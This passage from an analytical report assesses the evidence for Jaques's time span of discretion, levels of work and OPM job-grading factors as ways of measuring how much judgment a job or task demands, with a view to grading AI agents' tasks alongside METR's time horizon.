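| Choosing a laboratory's programme, given only a broad field such as AI safety | 7 years | V | 5 |

The two scales match here because each job has the sort of target that Jaques would expect, but they can easily grade the same job differently. If the research engineer's manager lists every test in the four-month evaluation and specifies what the report must contain, her job is still in stratum II by its time span, but the evaluation becomes level 1 work. She still has to keep it on schedule for four months, but she no longer has to decide what the company needs to know.

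The opposite can happen in a fast-moving field. Suppose a laboratory's director chooses the whole research programme but has no target more than nine months away. Choosing the programme is level 5 work, yet the time span puts the job in stratum II. Jaques's followers would probably say the interviewer had missed something. When a manager's time span seems too short, the Global RO trainers ask how far ahead the manager should be developing the team's abilities, and the answer might be several years. That could raise the director's job to a higher stratum, but the longer time span would then come from developing staff, not from choosing the programme.

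Rowbottom and Billis's definitions are also practical for testing AI agents because, unlike time span, they can grade a single task. For example, the researcher's one-hour decision about whether to scale up a post-training recipe is at least level 2, because nobody can specify the right answer beforehand. It may be closer to level 4, since the researcher has to weigh the recipe against the company's other uses for its computers. But someone has to judge the level from a description of the task, and two raters might well disagree.

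### Why Jaques thought time could stand for complexity

Jaques argued that a task becomes more complex as the time allowed for it grows. In Gould's summary, a longer path to completion brings more obstacles, more information to gather and more subsidiary tasks to organise. The worker also spends longer uncertain whether earlier decisions were right. Jaques thought that people experience this uncertainty as the weight of responsibility and expect higher pay because of it.

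His idea of complexity went beyond the number of steps in a task to include, in O'Reilly's list, how many variables are involved, how varied they are, how quickly they change and how closely they are interwoven. All four are usually greater for someone planning a year ahead than for someone planning a week ahead. During the engineer's four-month evaluation, for instance, the model might change, a colleague might leave and the company might make a new decision about what it wants to release.

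One of the Global RO trainers recalled that Jaques used to compare time span to a thermometer. People doubted at first that the length of a column of liquid had anything to do with heat, and the theory that explained the connection came much later. An audience member replied that two thermometers containing different liquids might not give the same reading. This is a good objection because, even if time tracks complexity within one occupation, a year's work might be much more complex in one occupation than in another.

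A corrosion test, for instance, might take two years simply because metal corrodes slowly. Jaques's definition partly addresses this problem by counting only periods in which the worker remains accountable for using judgment. Solaas and colleagues also warn that time span is not how far ahead a person must think or how long the effects of the work last. But somebody still has to decide whether looking after a slow test requires continuous judgment. Laner and colleagues similarly say that the method needs no ratings but that deciding what to measure involves judgment.

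The trainers accept that a long period doesn't always mean complex work. They say that somebody in stratum I or II could write a five-year plan for a very basic operation with few interdependent parts. In their view this doesn't count against the method, because only the time allowed for writing the plan matters, as with the 18-month forecast. But the example shows that they recognise complexity by signs other than time, and could in principle rate those signs directly.

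### The separate claim about people

Jaques also held that each person has a work-capacity, the longest period over which they can manage work towards a goal. He thought people with different capacities differ in kind as well as in degree, because they picture and organise their work in different ways. In later work with Kathryn Cason, he described four ways of processing information, which he called declarative, cumulative, serial and parallel. Serial and parallel processing correspond to the single and interdependent chains of strata III and IV.

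In Jaques's view, this capacity grows along a predictable path. GO Society's *A General Theory of Bureaucracy*, a summary of his book of that name, says that it typically matures by age 35 to 40, and later in people with higher potential. A strategy+business profile of Jaques reports that he saw management hierarchies as a natural expression of innate human capabilities and limits. A well-designed company would therefore move people into jobs that match their capacity as it develops.

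People sometimes use the same term for both theories. Saffo's *Time Span of Discretion* (2011) defines the term as the longest task an individual can successfully undertake. That definition is close to METR's time horizon, except that it uses calendar time. But the interview measures a job, and a manager can give an 18-month task to someone who will fail at it. An employer can therefore use time span to grade jobs without believing that people's capacity is innate or follows a fixed path.

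Analysts find it hard to separate the job from the person doing it. The Global RO trainers say that someone with stratum II capacity in a stratum III job will reduce the work to stratum II. Nancy Lee, a consultant whom Solaas and colleagues quote, often finds people in jobs above their capacity and considers the time spans of those jobs incorrect. She also finds the method difficult to use at the lower levels. Her solution combines a rough time span with the opinions of the manager and the manager's own manager about how the jobs compare.

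## How strong is the evidence for time span and levels of work?

About 20 studies have compared a job's time span with its rank or with felt-fair pay, the pay its holder considers fair, and most of them found strong correlations. But nearly all of them mixed junior and senior jobs, so they can't show whether time span measures how complex the work is or only how senior the job is. An AI agent has no rank, so a measure that only tracked seniority would be useless for grading its tasks.

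Craddock's *Requisite Organization Annotated Bibliography* (2014) lists most of these studies, many of them theses, with their samples and results. Craddock advocates the theory and calls it fundamental to the future of organisation studies, and his publisher, the GO Society, promotes Jaques's work. His tables are still useful, partly because they include several results that count against Jaques.

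### Do analysts agree on a job's time span?

With funding from the US Navy, Laner and colleagues spent 18 months trying out the method, mainly in industrial plants around San Francisco. They found that equally competent analysts could report different time spans for the same job, especially where people do one task at a time. They knew no analyst who would defend even his own measurements of such jobs with complete confidence. Analysts agreed much more closely on senior jobs, partly because the method allows a wider margin of error for those jobs.

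Laner and colleagues put the probable error at about 20% in either direction. A job measured at 11 months could therefore have a time span of nine to 13 months and belong to either stratum II or stratum III.

An analyst who misses the longest task can make a much bigger mistake. Jaques's handbook describes a plant manager with planning and development projects of two, three and five years. Such a manager spends most of their time on the ordinary running of the plant, where Laner and colleagues found no task longer than 18 months. The manager's boss could easily forget to mention the projects, and the measurement would then be 70% too low.

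In their view, Jaques had made such mistakes more likely by simplifying the method. Originally, analysts had to compare the manager's account with the jobholder's and gather data on at least two complete task cycles. Covering two cycles is impractical for a vice-president, because one cycle might last five to seven years, so the later version relies on the manager's account.

*Felt Fair Pay of Small to Medium-Sized Enterprise Owners in Finland* (Carraher and Carraher, 2005) reports that Hellriegel and French (1969) also found Jaques's concepts hard to measure, and that such difficulties led theorists to overlook his theory. It cites Bushe and Havlovic (1996) as an example of work on time span and its problems, without saying what that study found. However, it also notes that Jaques, Richardson, and Allison and Morfitt all reported success in measuring time span.

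Neither these accounts nor Craddock's tables give a figure for agreement between analysts, but the high correlations with pay are indirect evidence of reliability. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship. Random errors weaken correlations, so a measure's correlation with anything else can't normally exceed the square root of its reliability, where a reliability of 1 means no random error. If time span correlates at 0.90 with felt-fair pay, its reliability should be at least 0.81 (0.90 squared).

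That is good evidence that analysts can tell a foreman's job from a director's, but weaker evidence that they can tell apart jobs of similar rank. The inference also depends on the errors being random. An analyst who knows the job titles might keep asking about longer tasks when the job is a director's and accept the first answer when it is a clerk's. This would raise the correlation without making the measurements more accurate.

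### Does time span track felt-fair pay?

Jaques's own evidence came from 70 jobs at Glacier. Richardson (1971), in *Fair Pay and Work*, then tested the theory at the Honeywell Corporation, when some academics and managers were saying it lacked quantitative support. The publisher calls his study a "scientifically controlled experiment", but its main result is a correlation, which can't show how changing a job's time span would affect felt-fair pay.

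Craddock lists similar studies by Atchison, Krimpas, McGee, Cameron and Theocarakis, as well as Gould's study of library jobs. The table gives their results.

| Study | Jobs | Correlation between time span and felt-fair pay |
|---|---|---|
| Jaques | 70 at Glacier, from hourly workers to the general manager | 0.90, or 0.94 in a later account |
| Atchison | 108 scientists, engineers and mathematicians at two US Navy research sites | 0.90 |
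| Richardson | 180 middle managers | 0.86 |
| Gould | 37 in academic libraries, from clerks to librarians | 0.95 |
| Krimpas | 125 in ten British organisations, mostly from hourly workers to middle managers | 0.84 |
| McGee | 62 school administrators | 0.31 |
| Cameron | 185 below management level in eight British firms | 0.32 |
| Theocarakis | 46 in one of Krimpas's firms, nearly all below management level | 0.38 |

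A correlation of 0.86 means time span can account for about three-quarters (0.86 squared) of the variation in felt-fair pay. Atchison's result is especially relevant to AI research because his subjects were researchers and engineers.

Reanalyses of Krimpas's data gave very different results. Krimpas fitted a cubic curve and reported 0.84. Cameron fitted a straight line and got 0.59, although Craddock suspects that she counted some jobs twice. Theocarakis also looked for a straight-line relationship and got 0.97. A cubic curve can always fit the same numbers at least as well as a straight line, so Theocarakis's figure should not be higher than Krimpas's. The analysts must have used different jobs, or measured pay or time on different scales.

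Craddock's average for the studies that covered several levels is 0.89, which is probably too high. It appears to count Krimpas's data twice, once from Krimpas and once from Theocarakis, and to leave out Cameron's 0.59 and McGee's 0.31. Craddock thinks McGee probably misunderstood time span, misapplied the method and studied a chaotic organisation.

The average also seems to include a figure of 0.86 from *Level of work and felt fair pay* (Carraher and Chait, 1999), a study of 152 public employees. But according to Craddock's notes, this is a multiple correlation, which combines several predictors. Time span alone accounted for 35% of the variation in felt-fair pay, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.59.

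Felt-fair pay seems reasonable to ask about. Carraher and Chait found that people's answers were stable over three months, so they weren't just naming whatever figure came to mind. Carraher and Carraher surveyed 392 business owners in Finland and Latvia about the gap between their actual pay and what they thought they deserved. The gap accounted for 53–58% of the variation in satisfaction with pay, while actual salary accounted for 17–19%. That is unsurprising, since people who think they deserve more will usually say they are dissatisfied. The survey didn't measure time span.

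Two other studies often cited in this debate concern a different part of the theory. Gordon (1969) reviewed Jaques's work on pay and, by Craddock's account, suggested ways to check it against existing data. Nystrom (1973) did this with a random sample of 100 from a database of American careers, and found that Jaques's progression curves, which predict how people's pay rises with age, explained the pay in the sample. Craddock complains that academics ignored this result. It supports Jaques's account of how careers develop, but it doesn't show whether time span is a good measure of a job.

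### Why the correlation falls among similar jobs

The lowest correlations in the table, apart from McGee's, come from studies of jobs at a single level. This is a problem for applying time span to AI agents, because nearly all the tasks in METR's suite would belong to stratum I if a manager assigned them with realistic deadlines.

Milkovich and Campbell (1972) also studied a single level, surveying 167 keypunch operators, who typed data onto punched cards. Jaques had claimed that felt-fair pay would vary by no more than 5% either way among people in jobs with the same time span. Craddock reports that the standard deviation of the operators' felt-fair pay was 12.8% of the average. If their answers followed a bell curve, only about 30% were within 5% of the average.

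Craddock replies that Milkovich and Campbell never measured time span but assumed it was the same for everyone with the same job title. The objection is fair because the operators worked for several firms, whose supervisors may have checked their work at different intervals. Evans, who had worked with Krimpas on the British data, thought Jaques's 5% was absurdly precise but that the results still supported his general scale of fair pay.

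Defenders can also point out that correlations shrink when a sample covers a narrower range, but a rough calculation suggests that this explains only part of the drop. Height, for example, predicts weight fairly well among people of all ages, but poorly among adults who are all between 170 and 172 centimetres tall. On Cameron's logarithmic scale, stratum I (one day to three months) covers about 60% of the range from one day to five years. If time spans in her sample varied 60% as much as in the broader studies, the standard formula would reduce a correlation of 0.89 to about 0.76, which is still well above the 0.32 she found.

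Junior jobs therefore probably have more scatter of their own. Laner and colleagues saw this in graphs from Jaques's direct collaborators, where felt-fair pay varied most among the lowest jobs. Their simplest explanation was that wage earners also expect their pay to reflect other demands, such as physical effort, qualifications and experience. Workers at Glacier refused to let time span replace job evaluation, even as a trial.

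### Does time span measure complexity or rank?

In a 1971 thesis at Berkeley, Kvålseth studied 29 jobs at two sites, from hourly workers to supervisors. For these jobs, Craddock reports correlations of 0.93 between time span and ranking, and 0.96 between level of work and actual pay. Wirth, also at Berkeley, found a correlation of 0.95 between time span and level in the hierarchy among 121 managers in three transport companies. Hansen, then a graduate student there, compared time span with rank in the Canadian forces and found correlations of 0.96 in the air force, 0.84 in the army and 0.74 in the navy.

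The more closely time span follows rank, the less it can measure anything else, and at a correlation of 0.93 the two share 86% of their variation. Jaques's followers still treat these results as support, because a measure of responsibility ought to rise with rank.

Rank could also produce the correlation with felt-fair pay. Senior people have longer deadlines and expect to earn more, whether or not the deadlines affect that expectation. In experiments by Mahoney (1979), even students who had presumably never held such jobs agreed on what managers should earn. Craddock reports that the pay the students considered fair correlated with a position's reporting level at 0.93 among sociology students and 0.94 among business students. If students can judge fair pay from a job's place in the hierarchy, jobholders can too.

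A partial correlation estimates how closely time span and felt-fair pay would agree among jobs of the same rank:

r(TP·H) = (r(TP) − r(TH) × r(PH)) / √((1 − r(TH)²)(1 − r(PH)²))

Craddock's average correlations are 0.89 between time span (T) and felt-fair pay (P), 0.87 between time span and level in the hierarchy (H), and 0.915 between felt-fair pay and level. The partial correlation between time span and felt-fair pay, controlling for level, is 0.47, about half the original correlation. If the first average were 0.80, the partial correlation would be only 0.02. The three averages come from different samples, so neither result is a proper estimate, but they show that a high correlation proves little when level correlates so strongly with both measures.

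Atchison's results are the best sign that time span measures something besides rank. Among the scientists and engineers he studied, time span correlated more strongly with the pay they felt was fair (0.90) than with their civil service grade (0.87 in one organisation and 0.75 in the other).

Analysts usually know a job's rank when they measure it, which can affect how they classify it. Gould's tables imply that three of his borderline jobs had a time span of exactly three months, the boundary between strata I and II. He put the two nonprofessional jobs in stratum I and the professional one in stratum II. He knew which job was professional when he classified them, though he may well have been right about the work.

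Goodman (1967) is the best-known critic in this debate, but he tested whether managers at higher levels think further ahead, which is a claim about people rather than jobs. Among 141 managers, from foremen to general managers, level correlated 0.20 with how far ahead they thought and 0.10 with how much they lived for the future rather than the present.

Gould defends time span by saying that Goodman misunderstood it, and that a researcher can't measure it with a single question. Craddock adds that the correlations rose to 0.91 and 0.75 when Goodman used Jaques's definition of organisational level, and that Goodman abandoned his critical findings in 1973. Gould is right, but if Goodman's questions didn't measure time span, the higher correlations can't support it either. Craddock includes them when he sums up the evidence for time span.

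A small military study suggests that time span can change while rank stays the same. In *Application of Time Span Boundaries and Managerial Strata to Military Organizations*, Worth and Brooks (1983) interviewed US Army and Coast Guard commanders at three levels and asked each for the longest period over which he gave a subordinate commander complete discretion. Training for combat shortened these periods, and commanders at the same level differed largely because their missions required different amounts of combat training.

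Worth and Brooks concluded that the theory applied to military units, though they described their study as a pilot that could not substantiate a finding. Jaques explained the shorter periods by saying that his ranges were for peacetime and that war compresses them. But few people would say that a company commander's job becomes simpler as the unit prepares for war. If time spans shrink because events move faster, they measure the pace of work as well as its complexity.

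### How to separate complexity from rank

Researchers could settle much of this by comparing jobs of equal rank. They might take 100 jobs in the same pay grade, chosen so that their time spans vary widely, and remove the titles and salaries from the descriptions. Judges would rate each job's complexity without seeing any deadlines, and separate analysts would measure the time spans without seeing the ratings. The ratings and time spans should still correlate if time span measures complexity, but the correlation should be close to zero if it only measures rank.

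It would also help to compare junior specialists with senior managers when independent judges consider their work equally complex. Jaques's theory predicts that their time spans will be similar despite the difference in rank.

An experiment would be better still, because it could show whether time itself makes work more complex. A company could give several teams the same project and review some after six months and the others every month. Jaques would expect the teams with the longer interval to face more uncertainty and make more decisions themselves. If both groups made much the same decisions, the review interval would be a poor guide to the discretion the project demands.

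A discretion grade for AI tasks would need a similar test, holding human labour time constant instead of rank. It would check whether, among tasks that take people about eight hours, agents fail more often at those with higher grades. If they don't, the grade adds nothing to METR's measure.

### Are the levels distinct?

Correlations can't test Jaques's claim that work falls into separate strata, because they would be high whether felt-fair pay rises smoothly with time span or jumps at each boundary. To show that there is a boundary at one year, researchers would have to find that jobs with time spans of 11 and 13 months differ much more than jobs with time spans of 9 and 11 months. With a measurement error of 20%, they would need a large sample. Craddock's tables don't include this comparison.

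Gould concluded that his libraries had distinct levels, but his results fit a smooth scale just as well. Felt-fair pay was $15,000 to $20,000 in stratum I, $20,000 to $30,000 in stratum II and $30,000 to $35,000 or more in stratum III, so there was no gap between one level and the next. The time spans did bunch together, taking only seven values between two weeks and 18 months, but this may be because managers set deadlines by the calendar, and three months, six months and a year are obvious choices. Jaques's boundaries are also round numbers, so some bunching near them would occur even if work had no natural levels.

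He also noticed that the kind of work people did changed as time spans grew, much as Rowbottom and Billis described, and he found no serious conflict between their descriptions and the time spans. This is some of the only evidence that the two scales agree in practice. However, he judged both from the same interviews, and he hadn't planned to collect the descriptions when he designed the study. Someone who had just heard that a task would take 18 months might be more inclined to see the work as stratum III.

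Felt-fair pay seems to rise in regular steps. Mahoney and Weitzel (1978) surveyed 310 managers at a large Canadian manufacturer, who thought each level should earn about 1.30 times as much as the one below. Craddock considers this close enough to Jaques's estimate of 1.33 to confirm it. But these were the company's own reporting levels, not strata identified by time span. The managers may simply have thought the pay differences they were used to were fair.

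The evidence therefore supports using the levels as convenient bands, in the way that a school divides continuous marks into grades. It doesn't show that someone who can do the hardest work at one level would need a new kind of ability to do the easiest work at the next. Likewise, an AI agent that moved from level 1 to level 2 work on Rowbottom and Billis's scale might have improved gradually rather than gained a new kind of ability.

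### Can assessed capability predict managers' careers?

Jaques's claim that people differ in their capacity for work has been tested separately. Gillian Stamp, a colleague of his, developed an interview called the Career Path Appreciation, which places people on the same scale of levels as jobs. The interview takes about 90 minutes. Candidates read nine sets of six cards with phrases such as "Work within a given framework" and explain which phrase in each set is most and least like their own approach. They also try to work out the hidden rule for sorting a series of symbols, and they describe their past jobs. An assessor then estimates their current level and uses Jaques's progression curves to predict how far they will rise.

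In a report for the US Army Research Institute, Stamp (1988) followed lower and middle managers for 4 to 13 years after their assessments. She reported correlations of 0.7 to 0.9 between the assessments' forecasts and what later happened, a measure known as predictive validity.

These figures are remarkably high for predictions made years in advance, and they come from the person who devised the assessment. A forecast based only on a manager's age and current position might also do well, since a 35-year-old who already runs a department is more likely to reach the top than a 50-year-old who has never led one. The interview covers work history, so the assessor has this kind of information too. To be convincing, the assessment would have to predict careers better than age and position do. Employers would also have to decide promotions without seeing the results, because otherwise a high rating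 could help bring about the promotion it predicted.

Five years later, the psychologist Philip Lewis published what he described as the first figures on whether assessors agree, in *Career Path Appreciation (CPA) Data Reduction and Analysis* (1993). He scored interviews with 137 officers at the US Army War College, and an expert in Jaques's theory separately scored 52 of them. Their scores correlated at 0.81. This shows that the two raters ranked the officers similarly, but not that they assigned them to the same levels. The correlation would be just as high if one rater had scored everyone one level higher.

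He also had ratings of strategic thinking from the college's instructors for 32 of the officers, which correlated with assessed capability at 0.57 and 0.51. These correlations are much lower than Stamp's but in some ways more persuasive, because the officers were at a similar stage in their careers, so rank can't explain much of the result. The interview and the seminars may both have favoured people who explain themselves well, though.

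The officers' scores ranged from low level III to high level V. Lewis couldn't decide between two levels for 16 of the 137 officers (about 12%), so he put them exactly on the border. That is more than one would expect if people's capacities really fell into separate kinds.

Several studies have compared people's assessed capability with the level of their jobs. Craddock reports that only about half the employees were in a job that matched. In an unpublished Canadian study by Capelle, 23% of people were too capable for their jobs and 26% were not capable enough. Craddock blames personnel departments for putting people in the wrong jobs, but errors in measuring either the people or the jobs would also produce mismatches. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to check whether the people who seemed to be in the wrong jobs did worse at them.

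## Are there better-tested measures of how much judgment a job requires?

Some employers and researchers rate discretion directly instead of inferring it from time. These ratings are better tested than time span in one respect, because researchers have published how closely raters agree. Raters tend to agree well on a job's total score but less well on separate factors, and they may struggle to tell a job's autonomy from the knowledge it needs. The wording of these measures is probably more useful for grading AI tasks than the scores they produce.

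### The Factor Evaluation System

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sets the rules for grading federal jobs. Under its Factor Evaluation System, a classifier rates a job on nine factors, adds up the points and converts the total into a grade from GS-1 to GS-15. Three of the factors concern discretion. The table condenses their definitions from OPM's *Introduction to the Position Classification Standards* (2009), with the points for each level in brackets.

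| Level | Supervisory controls | Guidelines | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supervisor gives clear, detailed instructions and controls the work closely (25) | Detailed guidelines cover everything important (25) | Little or no choice about what to do (25) |
| 2 | Supervisor indicates generally what to do; employee refers unfamiliar problems back (125) | Employee chooses among established procedures (125) | Employee has to recognise a few easily distinguished situations (75) |
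| 3 | Supervisor sets objectives, priorities and deadlines; employee plans the steps (275) | Guidelines have gaps, so employee interprets and adapts them (275) | Employee analyses the issues and may choose from many alternatives (150) |
| 4 | Supervisor sets overall objectives; the two agree on projects and deadlines (450) | Guidelines are scarce or of limited use (450) | Employee deals with unusual circumstances and conflicting data (225) |
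| 5 | Supervisor defines only a broad mission and normally accepts the results (650) | Only broad policy statements exist (650) | Major uncertainty about the approach or how to evaluate results (325) |
| 6 | – | – | Employee has to find out what the problem is (450) |

The supervisory factor mostly measures the discretion a supervisor grants. It covers how the supervisor assigns the work, what the reviewer looks at, and how often anyone checks. A manager who checks each month only that a project still fits company policy leaves more discretion than one who goes through every calculation each month, even though the time span is the same in both cases.

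The guidelines and complexity factors come closer to measuring the discretion a job demands. OPM distinguishes guidelines from knowledge with the example of a medical technologist who knows three or four standard tests for a diagnosis. If the laboratory's policy allows only one of them, the technologist needs the same knowledge but has less to decide.

OPM wrote these definitions for jobs, but they also fit single tasks reasonably well. The 600 hours of photograph labelling would be level 1 for both guidelines and complexity, a total of 50 points. The one-hour decision about whether to scale up a post-training recipe would be about level 4 for guidelines and level 5 for complexity, a total of 775. Its supervisory score would depend on the company, and could be 650 if the researcher's choice normally stands or much lower if a manager checks the reasoning first.

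These totals don't mean that the decision demands 15 times as much discretion, because the points reflect OPM's view of what should count towards pay and the steps between levels are unequal. The full score would be a worse measure of discretion, because knowledge alone can earn 1,850 points, more than the maximum for the three factors in the table combined (1,750).

OPM has begun to build competencies, the abilities a job requires, into its job classification standards. The first version for information technology jobs is dated April 2026 (OPM, *Issuance of the Competency Based Position Classification Standard for the Information Technology* series, 2026). Classifiers still have to match a job's duties to grade or factor levels (OPM, *Competency-Based Classification Process Guidance*).

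### A guide for research jobs

OPM's *Research Grade Evaluation Guide* (2006) covers nonsupervisory research jobs from GS-11 to GS-15. It first separates research from development. In development, somebody defines or assigns the problem in advance, and the work has predictable outcomes or measurable results. Researchers are relatively free to explore promising areas, and it is hard to define beforehand what they should find. Development jobs have a separate guide, and the US Geological Survey runs reviews under both guides, according to its *Research and Equipment Development Grade Evaluation*.

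Most of METR's tasks are development by these definitions, even when they involve machine learning. A longer time horizon on them is good evidence of progress in development, but OPM would not grade a researcher on that kind of work alone.

The guide has four factors, each with levels from A to E. OPM defines only A, C and E, and a classifier uses B or D for work that falls between them.

| Factor | Level A | Level C | Level E |
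|---|---|---|---|
| Research assignment | Objectives are easy to define and techniques fairly conventional | Problems are hard to define and need a series of related studies | Problems are exceptionally difficult and need novel or complex techniques |
| Supervisory controls | Supervisor assigns a specific problem and decides any change of plan | Researcher chooses projects and strategies; supervisor approves large investments | Supervisor mainly approves staff, funds and facilities |
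| Guidelines and originality | Existing theories and methods generally apply | Literature is contradictory, incomplete or largely absent | Almost no guidelines exist; researcher contributes major new theory or methods |
| Contributions, impact and stature | Papers fill narrow gaps | Publications are of considerable value to the field | Work moves science forward and others must take note of it |

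Levels A to E are worth 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 points. The last factor counts double, so it can account for up to 20 of the maximum 50 points. A total of 26 to 34 makes a job GS-13, 36 to 44 makes it GS-14, and 46 or more makes it GS-15.

### Grading a hydrologist's job

OPM's *Classification Appeal Decision* (2020) applies the guide to a real job. A research hydrologist at the US Geological Survey in Maine, who studied how carbon moves from land through rivers to the sea, argued that his GS-14 job should be GS-15.

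OPM first decided which work to count. It took four research projects from September 2013 onwards and left out his flood surveys, which were not research, and a new project that had no published results yet. It then rated the job on each factor:

- **Research assignment: D, 8 points.** The projects used complex techniques and answered important questions, which met level C. One paper also challenged the prevailing belief that most dissolved carbon in rivers escapes into the atmosphere. But the problems had not proved "unyielding" enough for level E, and the work had not yet changed any important theory.
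- **Supervisory controls: C, 6 points.** He developed hypotheses and research plans with substantial freedom. However, he could choose topics only within his assigned programme, and whoever funded a project had to approve it again each year.
- **Guidelines and originality: D, 8 points.** The existing literature was of limited use, so he adapted other researchers' methods. He also helped develop a new model of the intensity of the water cycle, but he hadn't discovered a complex theory or method.
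- **Contributions, impact and stature: D, 16 points.** He was the primary author of eight publications in the period, fewer than OPM expected at level E.

The total was 38 points, so the job stayed at GS-14.

OPM and the hydrologist's agency also disagreed about supervision, which he hadn't contested. The agency had rated it E, two levels higher than OPM did. The agency's rating would have brought his total to 42, still GS-14, but an E for contributions would then have been enough to make the job GS-15. With OPM's rating, he needed an E on all three of the other factors.

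The official job description had also described his technical supervision as "consultative" and guidelines as almost nonexistent, using the guide's own phrases for level E. OPM found both descriptions exaggerated. Written definitions make ratings easier to check, but people who want a higher grade can copy their wording.

His job would also be awkward to measure by time span. His projects usually lasted three to five years, which would put the job in stratum IV. But if his manager treated each year's approval as a new assignment, the time span would fall to one year, on the boundary between strata II and III.

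OPM's guide grades the researcher and the job together, because a capable researcher tends to expand an assignment. This may be a fair way to set pay, but it mixes the discretion a task demands with the discretion somebody exercised, which makes it unsuitable for testing AI agents. If evaluators did the same, a task would get a higher grade whenever a good agent did more with it, and the grade could no longer help explain why other agents failed.

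### Hay, Breaugh and O*NET

Many private employers use the Hay method, which now belongs to the consulting firm Korn Ferry. EBSCO's *Job Evaluation* lists "freedom to act" as one part of the method's accountability factor, alongside the nature and size of the job's impact. Rating these separately helps because a worker can have little to decide in a job where mistakes are very expensive. But employers add the ratings together, so two jobs can have the same accountability score for different reasons.

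In 1985 the psychologist James Breaugh published a questionnaire that asks workers about three kinds of autonomy. Workers rate nine statements on a seven-point scale of agreement, with three statements for each kind:

- **Methods:** whether workers can choose their procedures, as in "I am allowed to decide how to go about getting my job done".
- **Scheduling:** whether they control the order and timing of their work, as in "I have control over the scheduling of my work".
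- **Criteria:** whether they can influence the standards for judging their work, as in "I am able to modify what my job objectives are".

O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, uses broader questions. One is "How much decision making freedom, without supervision, does the job offer?" Another is how far workers can determine their own tasks, priorities and goals. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Work Context* includes nearly the same two items, the second under the name "Structured versus Unstructured Work".

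Freedom to decide averages 4.09 on a scale of 1 to 5 across 894 occupations, according to *Freedom to Make Decisions* on Singulariki, a website that republishes O\*NET data. The average occupation is therefore less than a point from the top of the scale. The item may identify jobs with very little freedom, but it is of little use for comparing a research director's freedom with a junior researcher's. On the question about structure, someone who chooses the order of their tasks might give the same answer as someone who sets the goals.

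### How closely do raters agree?

In 1979 an interim report for the National Academy of Sciences called the evidence on the reliability of job evaluation "not particularly encouraging". Arvey and Fossum quote this verdict in *Application of Personnel Assessment Concepts and Methods in Job Evaluation Procedures* and describe a later study with better results. Its raters scored 18 occupations twice on scales from O\*NET's predecessor, the Dictionary of Occupational Titles. The two sets of scores generally correlated in the 0.80s, although a few correlations were much lower.

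Madigan (1982), in *Job Evaluation as a Determinant of Job Worth*, had four raters evaluate the same 20 jobs with three methods. Two of the methods were a ten-factor plan that the employer had helped develop and a standard three-factor plan (knowledge, problem solving and accountability) much like Hay's. The table gives the correlations between raters for these two plans.

| Plan | Total scores, pairs of raters | Individual factors, average for each factor |
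|---|---|---|
| Ten-factor plan | 0.93 to 0.98 | 0.75 to 0.95 |
| Standard three-factor plan | 0.72 to 0.93 | 0.73 to 0.78 |

Averaging several raters' scores makes them more reliable. If r is the reliability of one rater's scores, the Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average of k raters:

r(k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is 0.75, about the level of Madigan's weaker factors, the average of three raters would have a reliability of 2.25/2.5, or 0.90. This is encouraging for a discretion grade, because three raters per task is affordable. But averaging only reduces errors that differ between raters. If all three raters assume that senior people's work needs more judgment, their average will contain the same mistake.

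In *A Meta-Analysis of Job Analysis Reliability*, Dierdorff and Wilson (2003) combined 299 reliability estimates from 46 studies. Agreement between raters averaged 0.77 for specific tasks, such as cleaning teeth with a water pick, and 0.61 for general activities, such as supervising others. The higher agreement on specific tasks disappeared when they adjusted the estimates to small groups of raters and short questionnaires. Raters mostly judged how often people did the work, how important or difficult it was and how long it took, so these averages are only a rough guide to how closely raters would agree on discretion.

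There is stronger evidence that vague questions reduce agreement among raters. Dierdorff and Morgeson (2009), in *Effects of Descriptor Specificity and Observability on Incumbent Work Analysis Ratings*, analysed ratings by 47,137 job holders in more than 300 occupations. Ratings of general, hard-to-observe things, such as personality traits, were less reliable and depended more on individual raters' habits. "Freedom to make decisions" is also fairly general and hard to observe. Raters would probably agree more if they were given a list of the decisions in a task and asked whether the instructions settled each one.

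When rating specific tasks, professional analysts seem to agree with one another more than job holders do, once differences in group size and number of questions are taken into account. Dierdorff and Wilson adjusted every reliability estimate to five raters and 100 questions, which gave 0.76 for analysts, 0.49 for supervisors and other experts, and 0.39 for job holders. Before the adjustment, the averages were 0.63 for analysts, 0.47 for experts and 0.77 for job holders, but those estimates came from groups of different sizes. The adjusted figures for analysts and experts rest on only ten and nine estimates, though the reversal is large.

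Some job holders may disagree because two people with the same title can do the job differently. The figures also don't show whether job holders report more discretion than outsiders see. The hydrologist's agency rated his independence higher than OPM did, but that is one case, and pay was at stake.

### Do the ratings measure more than rank?

Madigan's results cast doubt on whether discretion can be measured separately from a job's other demands. In the ten-factor plan, ratings of autonomy and impact rose and fell with ratings of knowledge, experience and communication skills. Madigan concluded that a single general factor, mostly knowledge, probably explained all these ratings. The three factors of the standard plan overlapped too. With one rater excluded, scores on different factors correlated at 0.83 on average, at least as high as the raters' average agreement on any one factor.

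He suggested that the scales may have missed real differences, or that people may judge a job's worth by a single internal standard, as Jaques believed. The employer may also have affected the result. It provided information and training, so the jobs with the most responsibility also needed the most knowledge. An AI company might have more jobs where one is high and the other is low, such as engineering jobs that require great skill but follow a tight specification.

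Madigan also thought that raters adjusted their factor scores until the totals matched the ranking they expected, which would explain why they agreed more on totals than on factors. His discussions with the raters partly confirmed this. Time span has a similar weakness when analysts know a job's rank.

Madigan also found significant differences between the results of his three methods and concluded that a job's pay grade is likely to depend on which method the employer uses. Therefore, even if raters using one method agree closely, another method might give a different answer.

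In federal jobs, discretion and rank are linked partly because of how grades are set. The Department of Defense's *GSLGEG DoD Supplementary Guidance* (2025), which covers team leaders, says that independence rises in proportion to grade and recommends the supervisory controls factor as a good indicator of independence. But classifiers use that factor to set the grade, so the two would rise together even if the ratings were inaccurate.

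The research guide is less tied to hierarchy. OPM allows a researcher to have the same grade as their supervisor and, in rare cases, a higher one. In Jaques's theory, the manager should always be one stratum higher.

### How they compare with time span

Time span is still easier to verify than any of these ratings, because anyone can check a date once a manager has committed to it, whereas two honest people can disagree about whether guidelines are "of limited use". The ratings give more information about why a job needs judgment, and some can describe a single task.

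| Measure | What it captures | Dependence on known rank | Use for a single task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time span | Longest period of judgment before a deadline or review | High correlation with rank, which analysts usually know | Poor, because it belongs to a whole job |
| Factor Evaluation System | Supervision, gaps in guidelines and uncertainty about what to do | Ratings help set the grade | Good for guidelines and complexity; supervision depends on the employer |
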